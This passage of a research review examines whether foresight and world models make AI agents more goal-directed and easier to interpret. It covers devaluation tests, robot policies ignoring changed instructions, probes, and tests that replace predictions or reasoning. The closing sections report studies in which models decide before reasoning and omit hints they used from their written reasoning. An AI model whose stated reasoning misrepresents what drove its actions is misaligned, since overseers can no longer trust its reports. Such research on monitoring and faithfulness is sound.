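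The table shows success rates on simulated customer service for an online shop, with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the agent:

| Simulator | 1 attempt | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts from a fixed prompt | 7.0% | 10.5% | 14.0% |
| Trained world model | 36.8% | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Looks up facts first | 63.2% | 75.4% | 79.8% |

The trained model is the smaller simulator from *Qwen-AgentWorld*. In the first column, the agent has no alternatives to choose between, so the differences show how much a wrong simulated response can disrupt a plan. Across all the tasks, looking up facts beat the fixed prompt by an average of 40 percentage points and beat the trained model by an average of 12. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also gained over the fixed prompt on every set of tasks.

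*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes a similar simulator, which can make up to eight read-only requests for each action. Neither design can look up things that no record contains, such as whether a customer will accept a replacement. In a live system, someone else could also change a record between the simulation and the real action.

These results are consistent with the experiment that used an exact simulator. Li, Inan and colleagues improved their agent's predictions, which wasn't possible in the interactive tasks of Qian and colleagues because the predictions there were already perfect. They also took most of the decisions away from the agent by using a fixed procedure to determine when it simulates and when it stops. WebDreamer, which gained from predicting the results of clicks, also follows a fixed procedure. Until agents become better at deciding when to simulate, it may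 be safer for designers to decide for them.

### Asking about the present instead of the future

Sometimes an agent is uncertain about the present. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar et al., 2026) gives the example of a car about to change lanes when its driver can't see the blind spot. A simulator might wrongly predict that the lane is clear, and the car would then hit another vehicle. A better response is to recognise that the blind spot is unknown and check it before changing lanes.

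Running more simulations is an inefficient way to discover an unlikely hidden hazard. If there is a 5% chance that another car is in the blind spot, ten independently sampled futures will all show a clear lane about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). An agent can get the 5% directly from a model that tracks the probabilities of possible present states.

Kumar and colleagues built such models for three text-based environments. In ALFWorld, the agent can ask where an object might be and get a list of possible places with their probabilities. If a mug is equally likely to be in any of ten cupboards and the agent finds four of them empty, the probability for each remaining cupboard rises from 1/10 to 1/6. The agent can also use a simple simulator, which in ALFWorld only checks whether a proposed action is possible.

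Agents with both tools outperformed the unaided agent in every combination of environment, language model and prompting method, and generally outperformed agents with only one of the tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained little in the two environments it had nearly mastered, but much more in BabyAI, where the agent navigates a grid and sees only part of it at a time.

One task was to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, which is also where the egg started. With only the simulator, Sonnet searched the fridge, shelves, drawers and many other places until it ran out of moves. With the belief model, it received a list of places where an egg could be, checked the more obvious ones, and then found the egg.

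The belief model had an unfair advantage because Kumar and colleagues wrote it by hand using the game's rules about where objects can start. It could rule out places where the game never puts eggs, which an agent in a real kitchen couldn't do. They also tested a version that remembered what the agent had seen but gave no information about unseen objects. It helped less than the full model, but it lacked both the game's rules and the probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two mattered.

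In another test, Kumar and colleagues isolated the effect of the probabilities. They changed ALFWorld so that objects were more likely to start in some places than others, then gave one group of agents a list of the possible places and another group the same list with probabilities. Both groups completed a similar share of tasks by the end, but the agents with probabilities found the objects sooner. Agents that aren't given the probabilities would need to learn accurate ones from experience to get the same benefit, which these experiments didn't attempt.

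## Whether foresight makes behaviour more goal-directed

A robot can complete a task without using the goal its operator gave it. *LangForce* (2026) describes a robot policy that learned from camera images without the written instructions. On 24 simulated tasks it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a policy that received the instructions. The test scenes resembled the training scenes so closely that the image largely determined what to do.

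Goal-directed behaviour changes when the goal or the expected results of actions change. Success on a fixed set of tasks doesn't measure this, because each scene always has the same goal. Foresight could therefore raise an agent's scores without making the agent more goal-directed.

### When an outcome loses its value

Psychologists test for goal-directed behaviour in animals with a procedure called outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food less attractive. For example, they may let the rat eat its fill, as *Predictive representations* (2024) describes, or pair the food with an injection that makes the rat ill, as in experiments reviewed in *Navigation through the complex world* (2023). Finally, they let the rat press the lever again, this time without delivering any food.

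The food is withheld during the test because a rat that received it could learn by trial and error to stop pressing. If the rat presses less from the start, it must have combined the facts that pressing produces this food and that the food is now bad, so its pressing was goal-directed. If it carries on, the pressing was habitual, meaning that the lever triggers the action regardless of the food's value. Rats tend to be goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training. This effect of extensive training is harder to reproduce in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five failed attempts to create habits in healthy people this way.

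The same distinction applies to artificial agents. The value of an action a in state s is

Q(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) r(s′), summed over s′,

where P is the agent's model of what the action does and r is the value its goal gives to each result. A model-based agent stores P and r separately and calculates Q when it has to choose. A model-free agent stores only Q.

Suppose the arm earns 10 points for putting a cup on the left tray and 6 for the right tray, and each movement succeeds 90% of the time. The expected values are 9 and 5.4, so both kinds of agent choose the left. The owner then decides that cups on the left tray are worth nothing. The model-based agent recalculates, gets 0 and 5.4, and switches to the right tray on its next movement. The model-free agent still has 9 and 5.4 in memory. If each worthless delivery lowers the stored value by a tenth, it makes five more deliveries to the left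 tray before it switches.

This is the main theoretical reason to expect foresight to make agents more goal-directed. But an agent can pass the test without using foresight, since a reactive policy can also receive its goal as an input.

### World models that did not help

*The LoCA Regret* (2020) adapted the psychologists' idea for reinforcement learning, and *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) simplified the resulting test. An agent can finish at T1 for a reward of 4 or at T2 for a reward of 2, and it learns to head for T1 from almost everywhere. The researchers then cut T1's reward to 1. For a while, the agent starts only in a small zone around T1 and can't leave that zone without ending the attempt, so it experiences the lower reward but gets no new practice elsewhere. If it combines the new reward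 with its model, it should head for T2 from any starting point outside the zone.

Wan and colleagues ran this test on PlaNet and DreamerV2, using a simulated arm that could reach either of two targets. Neither agent adapted, and MuZero had already failed the earlier version of the test. PlaNet's failure is the most informative because PlaNet compares predicted outcomes when it chooses an action.

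The problem was in what the agents had learned about rewards. Both agents train on stored past experience. When the old experience was kept, DreamerV2's model kept overestimating the reward at T1. When the researchers cleared it, the model learned the new reward at T1 but lost what it had learned about rewards everywhere else. PlaNet showed similar errors.

Experiments in a small grid world revealed two other causes. Three agents with world models did equally well before the change, but only one adapted to it. Of the two that failed, one updated only the value of its current state, so the lower reward at T1 never affected its choices in distant states. The other predicted two steps ahead without specifying the second action, so it predicted outcomes as if it would keep behaving as before.

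These agents are several years old, and they had to discover the new reward for themselves, which is harder than receiving a new goal from a person. The results show that a world model isn't enough for an agent to adapt to a new reward, but they don't show that an agent with an accurate model and the correct new goal would fail. One way to make adapting easier is to separate the reward from the rest of the model. In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) make the reward prediction depend only on a part of the latent state made of explicit symbols. Their agent can adapt to new rewards defined over those symbols without further interaction with the environment.

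Even a correct prediction may have too little influence on the choice. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, deliberately gave an agent both kinds of control, so that it would imitate everyday human behaviour. A language model predicts the results of each possible action and gives the action a value Q between 0 and 1. A separate memory supplies habits that match the current situation, each with a strength H. The agent takes the action with the highest

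U = w Q + (1 − w) H,

where w is lower for agents with a stronger disposition to habit and falls further under stress.

Suppose the goal is to cook dinner and a phone buzzes. Cooking has Q = 0.8 and H = 0, while checking the phone has Q = 0.3 and H = 0.9. With w at 0.9, cooking scores higher, 0.72 to 0.36. With the same predictions but w at 0.5, checking the phone scores higher, 0.60 to 0.40.

### Robots that go for the old target

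The most direct tests on robots change the instruction and leave the scene as it was. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, asked four robot policies for a different object from the one that normally went with each simulated scene. The new target was always visible, within reach and familiar from training. The table shows which object the robot tried to pick up:

| Policy | Predicts future images while acting | New target | Old target |
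|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | No | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | No | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| Fast-WAM | No | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA | Yes | 1.8% | 96.3% |

LingBot-VA's foresight didn't make it follow the new instruction. The four policies differ in many other ways, so the table can't show whether LingBot-VA would have done worse without its predictions.

A world action model can fail like this because the goal is already part of its prediction, p(v | o, l). If each training scene is paired with only one task, the model can predict the video v accurately from the scene o without using the instruction l. Given a new instruction, it may then still predict a video of the robot picking up the old target, and the robot will carry this out, acting out of habit even though it is using foresight.

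The policies can learn to use language when the scene doesn't show which task to do. Jiang and colleagues also replaced whole instructions with unrelated sentences. In LIBERO's "Object" group, where the scene does show the task, Fast-WAM still completed the original task 87.0% of the time. In the "Goal" group, where all the tasks share one scene, it completed 4.8%. Some failures closely resemble an animal's habits. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a policy reached for a bottle of salad dressing that the researchers had removed, and closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood.

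Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Decodability*, investigated why the instruction has so little effect on world action models. They propose that two signals compete inside the network. One, I, marks the object in the instruction, and the other, P, marks the object the robot is used to picking up. If B is the usual object, the network's representations of the two objects would be:

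| | Instruction names A | Instruction names B |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the image showing A | v_A + I | v_A |
| Part of the image showing B | v_B + P | v_B + P + I |

Here v_A and v_B describe what the objects look like. Subtracting the right-hand column from the left gives I in the first row and −I in the second, so the researchers could isolate I by comparing the same image under two instructions.

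They then strengthened I in a model called OpenWAM without retraining it, and its success rate on tasks that asked for an unusual object rose from 3.8% to 53.0%. Moving P to the requested object had almost the same effect, raising success to 50.8%. In another experiment, they trained the model to make the requested object easier to identify from its internal activity. Success rose from 5.1% to 65.1% on LIBERO-CF, a benchmark from *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) that pairs familiar scenes with alternative instructions.

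These changes gave the instruction more influence without adding lookahead. The main obstacle to goal-directed behaviour in these robots was a weak goal signal.

### How much of its ability an agent uses

A language-model agent may understand its goal and still make little effort to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this by comparing an agent's performance with what its capabilities would allow:

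GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R_c] − E[R₀]).

E[R] is the agent's average score, E[R₀] is the average from random actions, and E[R_c] is the best average possible for an agent with the same capabilities. A GD of 1 means the agent makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, the agent has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so a good estimate requires several. To find out how well the agent can measure, the researchers also ask it to just estimate one block's height. They then simulate which blocks it would choose if it measured that well in the full task.

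Suppose there are three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 cm tall. The possible two-block towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm tall, so choosing at random gives an average of 16 cm. One agent measures carefully when measuring is its only task, and with that skill it could average 17.8 cm. In the full task it measures each block only once and averages 17.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17.2 − 16) / (17.8 − 16), or about 0.67. A second agent measures poorly even when measuring is its only task, and could average at most 17.0 cm. If it reaches that average in the full task, its goal-directedness is 1, although its towers are shorter than the first agent's.

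Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025 and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Encouraging the agent to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it fully goal-directed. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property.

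The method assumes that agents know how to combine the parts of a task, and that a short task requires less goal-directedness than a long one. It also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early might instead be pursuing a goal it learned in training, such as giving short answers.

The measure doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so an agent without foresight can score 1. Foresight could also improve performance without changing the score. If a world model raised the first agent's average to 17.33 cm and its potential to 18 cm, its goal-directedness would still be about 0.67. Researchers using this measure to study foresight would therefore have to re-estimate the agent's capabilities after adding foresight.

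### What competence at many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent can't be good at a wide range of multi-step goals unless its policy contains information about how the environment works. The proof covers environments with at least two actions and a finite number of states, where the agent can fully observe the current state and can reach any state from any other. The probabilities of each action's effects must also stay the same over time.

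The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal can have up to n subgoals in sequence, and it can offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It is then possible to work out from the agent's choices an estimate P̂ of the probability P that any given action leads from one state to another. For n above 1, the error is at most

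|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For an event with a probability of 0.5 and a perfect agent that can handle 51 subgoals, this is √(0.5 / 50), or 0.1. The estimate must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Other cases are:

| True probability P | Subgoals n | Shortfall δ | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
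| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

The third and fourth rows show that even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability of the rare event, so the agent's model might treat that event as impossible.

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which alternative it pursues. Suppose a push knocks over the wine glass 70% of the time, and the agent must push it 50 times, standing it up again after each fall. It can succeed with either at most k falls or more than k, but its first action commits it to one of these alternatives. A perfect agent will choose the more likely outcome, which is "more than k" when k is 34 or lower and "at most k" when k is 35 or higher. We can therefore estimate the probability of a fall from the value of k at which the agent switches, since 35 out of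 50 is 70%.

An observer learns much less from an agent that pursues only immediate goals. If the agent lifts the cup instead of sliding it, the observer can tell that lifting is at least as likely to keep the glass upright, but not whether the chance is 90% or 20%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind needn't contain any information about how large a transition probability is.

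A simplified version of the procedure was also tested on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption.

The theorem is evidence against a strong reading of Brooks's view, on which an agent could be generally capable without any model of the world. But as Richens and colleagues emphasise, it shows only that the policy contains information about the world. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions without predicting anything. The observer makes the predictions by asking the agent many questions and analysing its choices.

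The theorem shows that competence at many goals requires knowledge of what actions do. This is the converse of the claim that foresight makes behaviour more goal-directed, and an agent can have that knowledge and still act out of habit. The theorem also does not apply to the robots that kept going for the old target, because they fail at goals that a competent agent could achieve easily.

### Maps and plans inside a language model

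An agent's choices can't show whether it uses its knowledge when it acts, so some researchers look inside the network. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the open-weight language model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through grids of up to 15 × 15 squares. The model received the whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square by choosing one move at a time.

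In some grids, the agent needed a key to get through a locked door. It collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In a third kind of grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The agent picked up that key 67.3% of the time, whereas an agent indifferent to keys would be expected to take that route about half the time.

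Removing the door resembles devaluation, since it takes away the key's value. The agent mostly passes this test by leaving the key alone. Its remaining attraction to the key is unlikely to be a habit from practice in these grids. Arghal and colleagues suggest it comes from the model's training text, in which picking up keys usually means progress in a game.

They also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% of squares correctly. These probes placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average, but often missed walls. The inaccuracies in this reconstruction help explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average across the test conditions, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. Some of these matches would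 occur by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is right.

Another probe tried to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. The model reasons in writing before each move, and the probe's accuracy depended on whether it used activity from before or after that reasoning:

| Moves predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
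| The first | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| All of the first five | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |

After the agent reasoned, probes could decode its next move more accurately, but longer sequences of moves less accurately. Their accuracy in reconstructing the map also fell from 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from a broad picture of the task toward the immediate action.

The comparison with random guessing makes the 7.3% look more impressive than it is. Agents often move several squares in the same direction, so a probe could beat random guessing by predicting a straight line. Also, the map shows the present grid and the plan is a list of moves, so neither is a prediction of a future state.

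The evidence that the agent uses these representations is weak. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the description is close to giving the model a different grid, so it shows that the moves depend on the input but not that the model uses the map the probes reconstructed.

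### The objection that goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. When a mouse runs through a maze toward a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. All three goals would lead it along the same path. An experimenter can replace the cheese with bread to test whether the mouse is seeking cheese or relief from hunger, but there are always finer distinctions to test. On this view, a measure of goal-directedness describes how well the researcher's model fits the agent's behaviour, not a property of the agent.

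They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognise it.

This experiment shows that a network's raw weights are hard to read, but its activity while it runs may be easier. Ji and colleagues found a signal for the requested object in the activity of a world action model, and strengthening that signal changed what the robot picked up. But the researchers had supplied the goal that the signal represents, so the result doesn't show that they could discover an unknown one.

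The broader objection is strongest when researchers try to discover what an agent ultimately wants, and much weaker when they state the goal in advance. If an operator asks for the butter and the robot picks up the soup, the robot has failed to follow the instruction, however one describes its real goal. Everitt and colleagues likewise measure progress toward the goal in the prompt. Rajcic and Søgaard largely accept this reply and agree that such measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

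### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of foresight on an agent's response to a changed goal. Hamrick and colleagues switched search on and off in MuZero but kept each task's goal the same. In the matched comparison behind Simple-WAM, switching on run-time prediction brought large benefits on some new tasks, but no task called for a different object in a scene that the robot associated with an old one. Jiang and colleagues did change the goal in familiar scenes, but their policies differed in many ways besides foresight.

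A suitable experiment would combine the two approaches. Researchers would train one agent and test it with and without its predictions, on both the old goal and a new one. If foresight raised success from 85% to 90% on the old goal and from 30% to 70% on the new one, 5 of the 40 points gained on the new goal would be a general improvement, and the other 35 would be specific to the change of goal. Both versions would need to receive the new goal in the same form, and the version without predictions would need to be trained to act without them. Otherwise it might fail only because it lacked an input it was trained to use.

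Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment that could serve as a starting point. An artificial agent learns by trial and error to respond to cues for rewards. Researchers train one copy briefly and another at length, then make one outcome worthless and test both copies without feedback. If the agent has separable parts for habitual and goal-directed control, they can also switch off the habitual part and see whether the agent stops responding for the worthless outcome.

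Language models' pretraining data includes descriptions of habits and devaluation, so the models may behave as the textbooks describe. Schulz and Scheuber would therefore also test an untrained copy that receives the training history only as a written account. If that copy responds in the same way, the result can't be attributed to what the agent learned from its own actions.

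## Whether foresight makes behaviour easier to interpret

A person who looks at an agent's prediction might learn what the agent is about to do, or why. This depends on whether the person can read the prediction, whether it helps them foresee or explain the agent's behaviour, and whether it affects what the agent does.

For an operator watching the arm carry a cup past a wine glass, the answers can differ:

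| What the operator could look at | Readable? | Helpful? | Does the movement depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video of the cup clearing the glass, which the arm follows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A close-up of the cup with the glass out of view, which the arm follows | Yes | A little | Yes |
| A convincing video that has no effect on the arm's controller | Yes | Only if it happens to match | No |
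| A separate program's accurate forecast of the arm's movement | Yes | Yes | No |
| Latent states that the arm's planner compares | No | No | Yes |

MuZero belongs in the last row, and so does Simple-WAM, which never produces a finished video. Wang and colleagues' ForeWAM also belongs there, because it gives a robot policy information about the future without decoding it into images.

### Watching what a robot expects

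*GreenWAM* (2026) decoded a world action model's predictions into images each time the model replanned, then compared them with what the camera later recorded. In successful attempts under standard conditions, the predictions were a median of 9.6 decibels more accurate than a guess that nothing would move, meaning their squared error was about one-ninth as large.

Seeing a robot's predicted images might help a person catch a mistake before it happens. In one failure, the robot had to arrange blocks, and the predicted images correctly showed them ending up in the wrong order, so a person who saw the images could have stopped the robot. In another failure, in altered surroundings, the predicted images didn't match what happened and would have misled a viewer. These two examples can't show how often a person would catch a mistake in time.

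### Explaining a failure

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tested whether generated images help people who aren't AI experts diagnose a failure. Seventy participants watched an agent in a simple two-dimensional game try to make coffee from a fictional recipe. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed the scene so that the agent failed or wasted time. Participants picked the object involved from a list of four and what had happened to it from another list of four, so a random guess at both had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

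All participants saw a video and four still images. For 37 of them, each still came with a picture of the scene the agent would have needed to see in order to make the right move. The table shows how many diagnoses were correct:

| What the researchers changed | With the expected scene | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5% | 33.3% |
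| Blocked an essential object | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

Singh and colleagues generated the pictures with a model they added to DreamerV3. They trained it on DreamerV3's training records in reverse order, so it predicts the earlier state from the later one and the action between them. Given the right action and its result, it generates a scene that would normally have come before. The agent doesn't use this model to choose its actions, so the experiment shows that the pictures help people, but not that they depict what drives the agent.

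The study also deliberately overfitted each agent by training it in a single unchanging scene, so that it would struggle when something moved. The reverse model learned from the same scene, so its pictures probably showed the scene much as it had been in training, and participants could find the change by comparing them with the current scene. A photograph of the original scene might have worked just as well, but the study didn't test one. An agent trained in many different kitchens would have no single expected scene to show.

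Participants who saw the pictures also reported more trust in the system. This could be a problem with other agents if readable predictions increase people's trust even when the agent doesn't use those predictions to choose its actions.

### Forecasting the failures of another agent

People can also use a world model to foresee the behaviour of an agent that makes no predictions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, trained a separate model on the records of an agent's training. The model predicts the agent's actions as well as their results, so it can imagine a whole attempt from a description of the starting conditions, such as the layout of a car park. For each imagined attempt, it computes

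score = Σ (chance that the attempt ends at step t) × (estimated chance of failure if it ends there), summed over t,

and averages the scores of several attempts. If an attempt is equally likely to end at step 10, with a 20% chance of failure, or at step 20, with an 80% chance, its score is 0.5.

Xu and colleagues compared DreamTest with five models that estimate failure directly from the starting conditions. They used two measures, AUROC and AUPRC. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so random guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC is roughly the share of real failures among the cases a model flags, averaged over a range of thresholds, so random guessing gives the failure rate.

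| Task | Failure rate | AUROC, DreamTest | AUROC, best alternative | AUPRC, DreamTest | AUPRC, best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 1.4% | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 6.6% | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Driving around a track | 12.8% | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

DreamTest ranks risky conditions well above safe ones, but when failures are rare, most of its warnings are false alarms. It is more useful for choosing which conditions to test. When ten DreamTest models were used together to choose 50 conditions for a real test in the simulator, the best search methods found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 with the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. The best alternatives found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8.

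The tested agents were trained with standard methods that use no world model. A person can therefore get some of the benefit of foresight with a purely reactive agent, as long as a separate model supplies the predictions. Xu and colleagues measured only the failure scores, so we don't know whether watching the imagined attempts would help people understand why the agent fails.

### What behaviour alone leaves open

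When people can't see an agent's predictions, they have to judge how it will act from how it has acted before. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that this is sometimes impossible. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the best result according to its world model, and that this model is correct for the environment where people have observed it. Even then, the agent's past behaviour may not determine what it would choose in a changed environment.

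Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. The results also depend on blood pressure, which can be at one of two levels. Suppose the patients start taking a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at the level that 40% of patients had before. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on all past observations but disagree about what happens next:

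| Success rate | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Past patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the new drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the new drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An agent with the first model would switch everyone to B, and one with the second would switch everyone to A. The observed behaviour doesn't show which model the agent has. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can recover a capable agent's world model, but their proof doesn't help here because the two models agree about the original environment.

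Bellot and colleagues also prove when an observer can rule out an action. In this example, the observer can rule out treatment A only if

P(success and the new level, under B) + P(failure and the new level, under A) > 1.

In the past records, these probabilities are 40% and 20%, which add up to only 60%, so the observer can't rule out A. The condition for ruling out B fails too. This is because the records don't show how patients who had the other blood pressure level would respond at the new one. If 95% of patients had already been at the new level, the two probabilities could have been 90% and 40%, and the observer could have ruled out A. When people know that something in the environment has changed but not how, they can't rule out any action.

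Displaying the agent's predictions for the new patients would resolve the uncertainty in this example, but only if the agent chose the treatment because of those predictions.

### The replacement test

Researchers can check whether a prediction affects an agent's action by replacing the prediction and watching the action. They keep the agent's observation and goal the same, replace its prediction ŝ′ with a different one, ŝ″, and compare p(a | s, ŝ′) with p(a | s, ŝ″). Agima's developers used blank images as replacements, but these can disrupt a network simply because they are unfamiliar. The replacement should therefore be a plausible alternative, such as the cup passing on the other side of the glass.

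Researchers also need to put the original prediction back and check that nothing changes. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports this check at one moment in a robot's task. Reinserting the text the robot had just written changed its next action by up to 0.024, compared with 0.092 for the largest component of that action. A replacement prediction has to change the action by clearly more than that to count as evidence.

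### Replacing generated video

In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the predicted futures inside two world action models while the robots were acting. They either mixed noise into the predicted frames or reversed their order. Even at the highest noise level, the actions changed by less than 1% and success barely changed. Reversing the frames changed the actions by about 2% on familiar tasks and lowered success by 6% to 11%. In altered surroundings, it changed the actions by 13% to 14% and lowered success by 24% to 32%.

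Tang and colleagues conclude that the robots rely much more on the order of events in the prediction than on its exact content. If they are right, a viewer who studies the details of a predicted video may be looking at things that don't affect the robot. For example, the gap between the cup and the glass could be clear in the video but not affect the robot's movement.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The noise made up at most half of the mixture, so the rough layout of the scene may have survived. Reversing the frames also changes what they show, since a cup that should be rising now comes down. Neither change replaced the prediction with a different but plausible one, so the experiment shows that the prediction influences the action but not which parts of the prediction matter.

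### Replacing written reasoning

Text is easier to replace than video. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) studied language-model agents that had to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They made pairs of task histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, let the agent write its reasoning for each, and then swapped the reasoning between the two.

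The language model Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it used the reasoning it had written for the locked version, but it moved the file in 43 when given its reasoning for the unlocked version. It moved the unlocked file in 45 pairs with that same reasoning, so the history made almost no difference once the reasoning was fixed. Qwen3.5-9B moved the file in 41 of 104 pairs whether or not it was locked.

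Changing the reasoning did not always change the agent's move. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the sentences about whether the file was locked, the move changed in just one pair. The agent apparently followed the conclusion about what to do rather than the description of the situation. When the lock had changed during the task and the agent had to work out the lock's current state, swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B. The reasoning in these tests was mostly about the present, so the results are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

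*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines two robot policies that write their reasoning before they move. In one scene, the driving policy Alpamayo 1.5 was about to turn left and wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green. When the researchers replaced this with text about the yellow left-turn arrow, the policy planned to slow down and stop. They then built a system that steers the policy toward correct reasoning as it writes. With this system, the collision rate on 300 difficult driving clips fell from 15.3% to 10.7%.

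The other policy, DeepThinkVLA, controls a robot arm. Karnik and colleagues ran it 100 times in simulation with each of several kinds of text:

| Text given to the robot | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% |
| Correct reasoning | 89% |
| Its own reasoning, with the intended action reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No text | 91% |

The differences could be due to chance. Replacing the text changed the robot's movements, but not in the direction the new text described. When the robot wrote that it would grasp or release something, its gripper moved that way in the next ten steps only 9% of the time, and the opposite way 15% of the time. The gripper usually didn't move, perhaps in some cases because the text described a later step.

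*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* found that the reasoning had more influence on the same policy's actions. Swapping object names in the reasoning hurt performance more than six other kinds of corruption did. Karnik and colleagues also changed the object names and saw no drop in success, but they used different test scenes and changed the text only where it made a relevant claim. Even for one robot, the reasoning's influence can evidently depend on which words are changed and on the task.

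### Decisions that come before the reasoning

An action can follow the written reasoning even if that reasoning didn't produce the decision. A model might choose an action, write text that supports it, and then act on the text. The replacement test would show that the text affects the action, but a reader still wouldn't learn why the model chose that action.

Several studies suggest that language models can decide what to do before they write out their reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's internal activity whether it would call a software tool, in some cases before it had written anything. When they altered that activity to favour the opposite decision, the model's behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision.

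In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could read a model's final answer to easy questions of fact from its internal activity long before the answer was apparent in the text. But on hard scientific questions that take several steps, the models seemed to work the answer out as they wrote. This fits the results of Mouseli and Moayedi, whose agents had to combine several events to know which files were locked. Filler text of the same length as the reasoning didn't help these agents avoid mistakes, so at least some of the benefit came from the reasoning's content.

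A model's reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models mentioned a hint they had used in only 1% to 20% of cases. It also cites Young (2026), who tested 12 open-weight models and found that their faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and that training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

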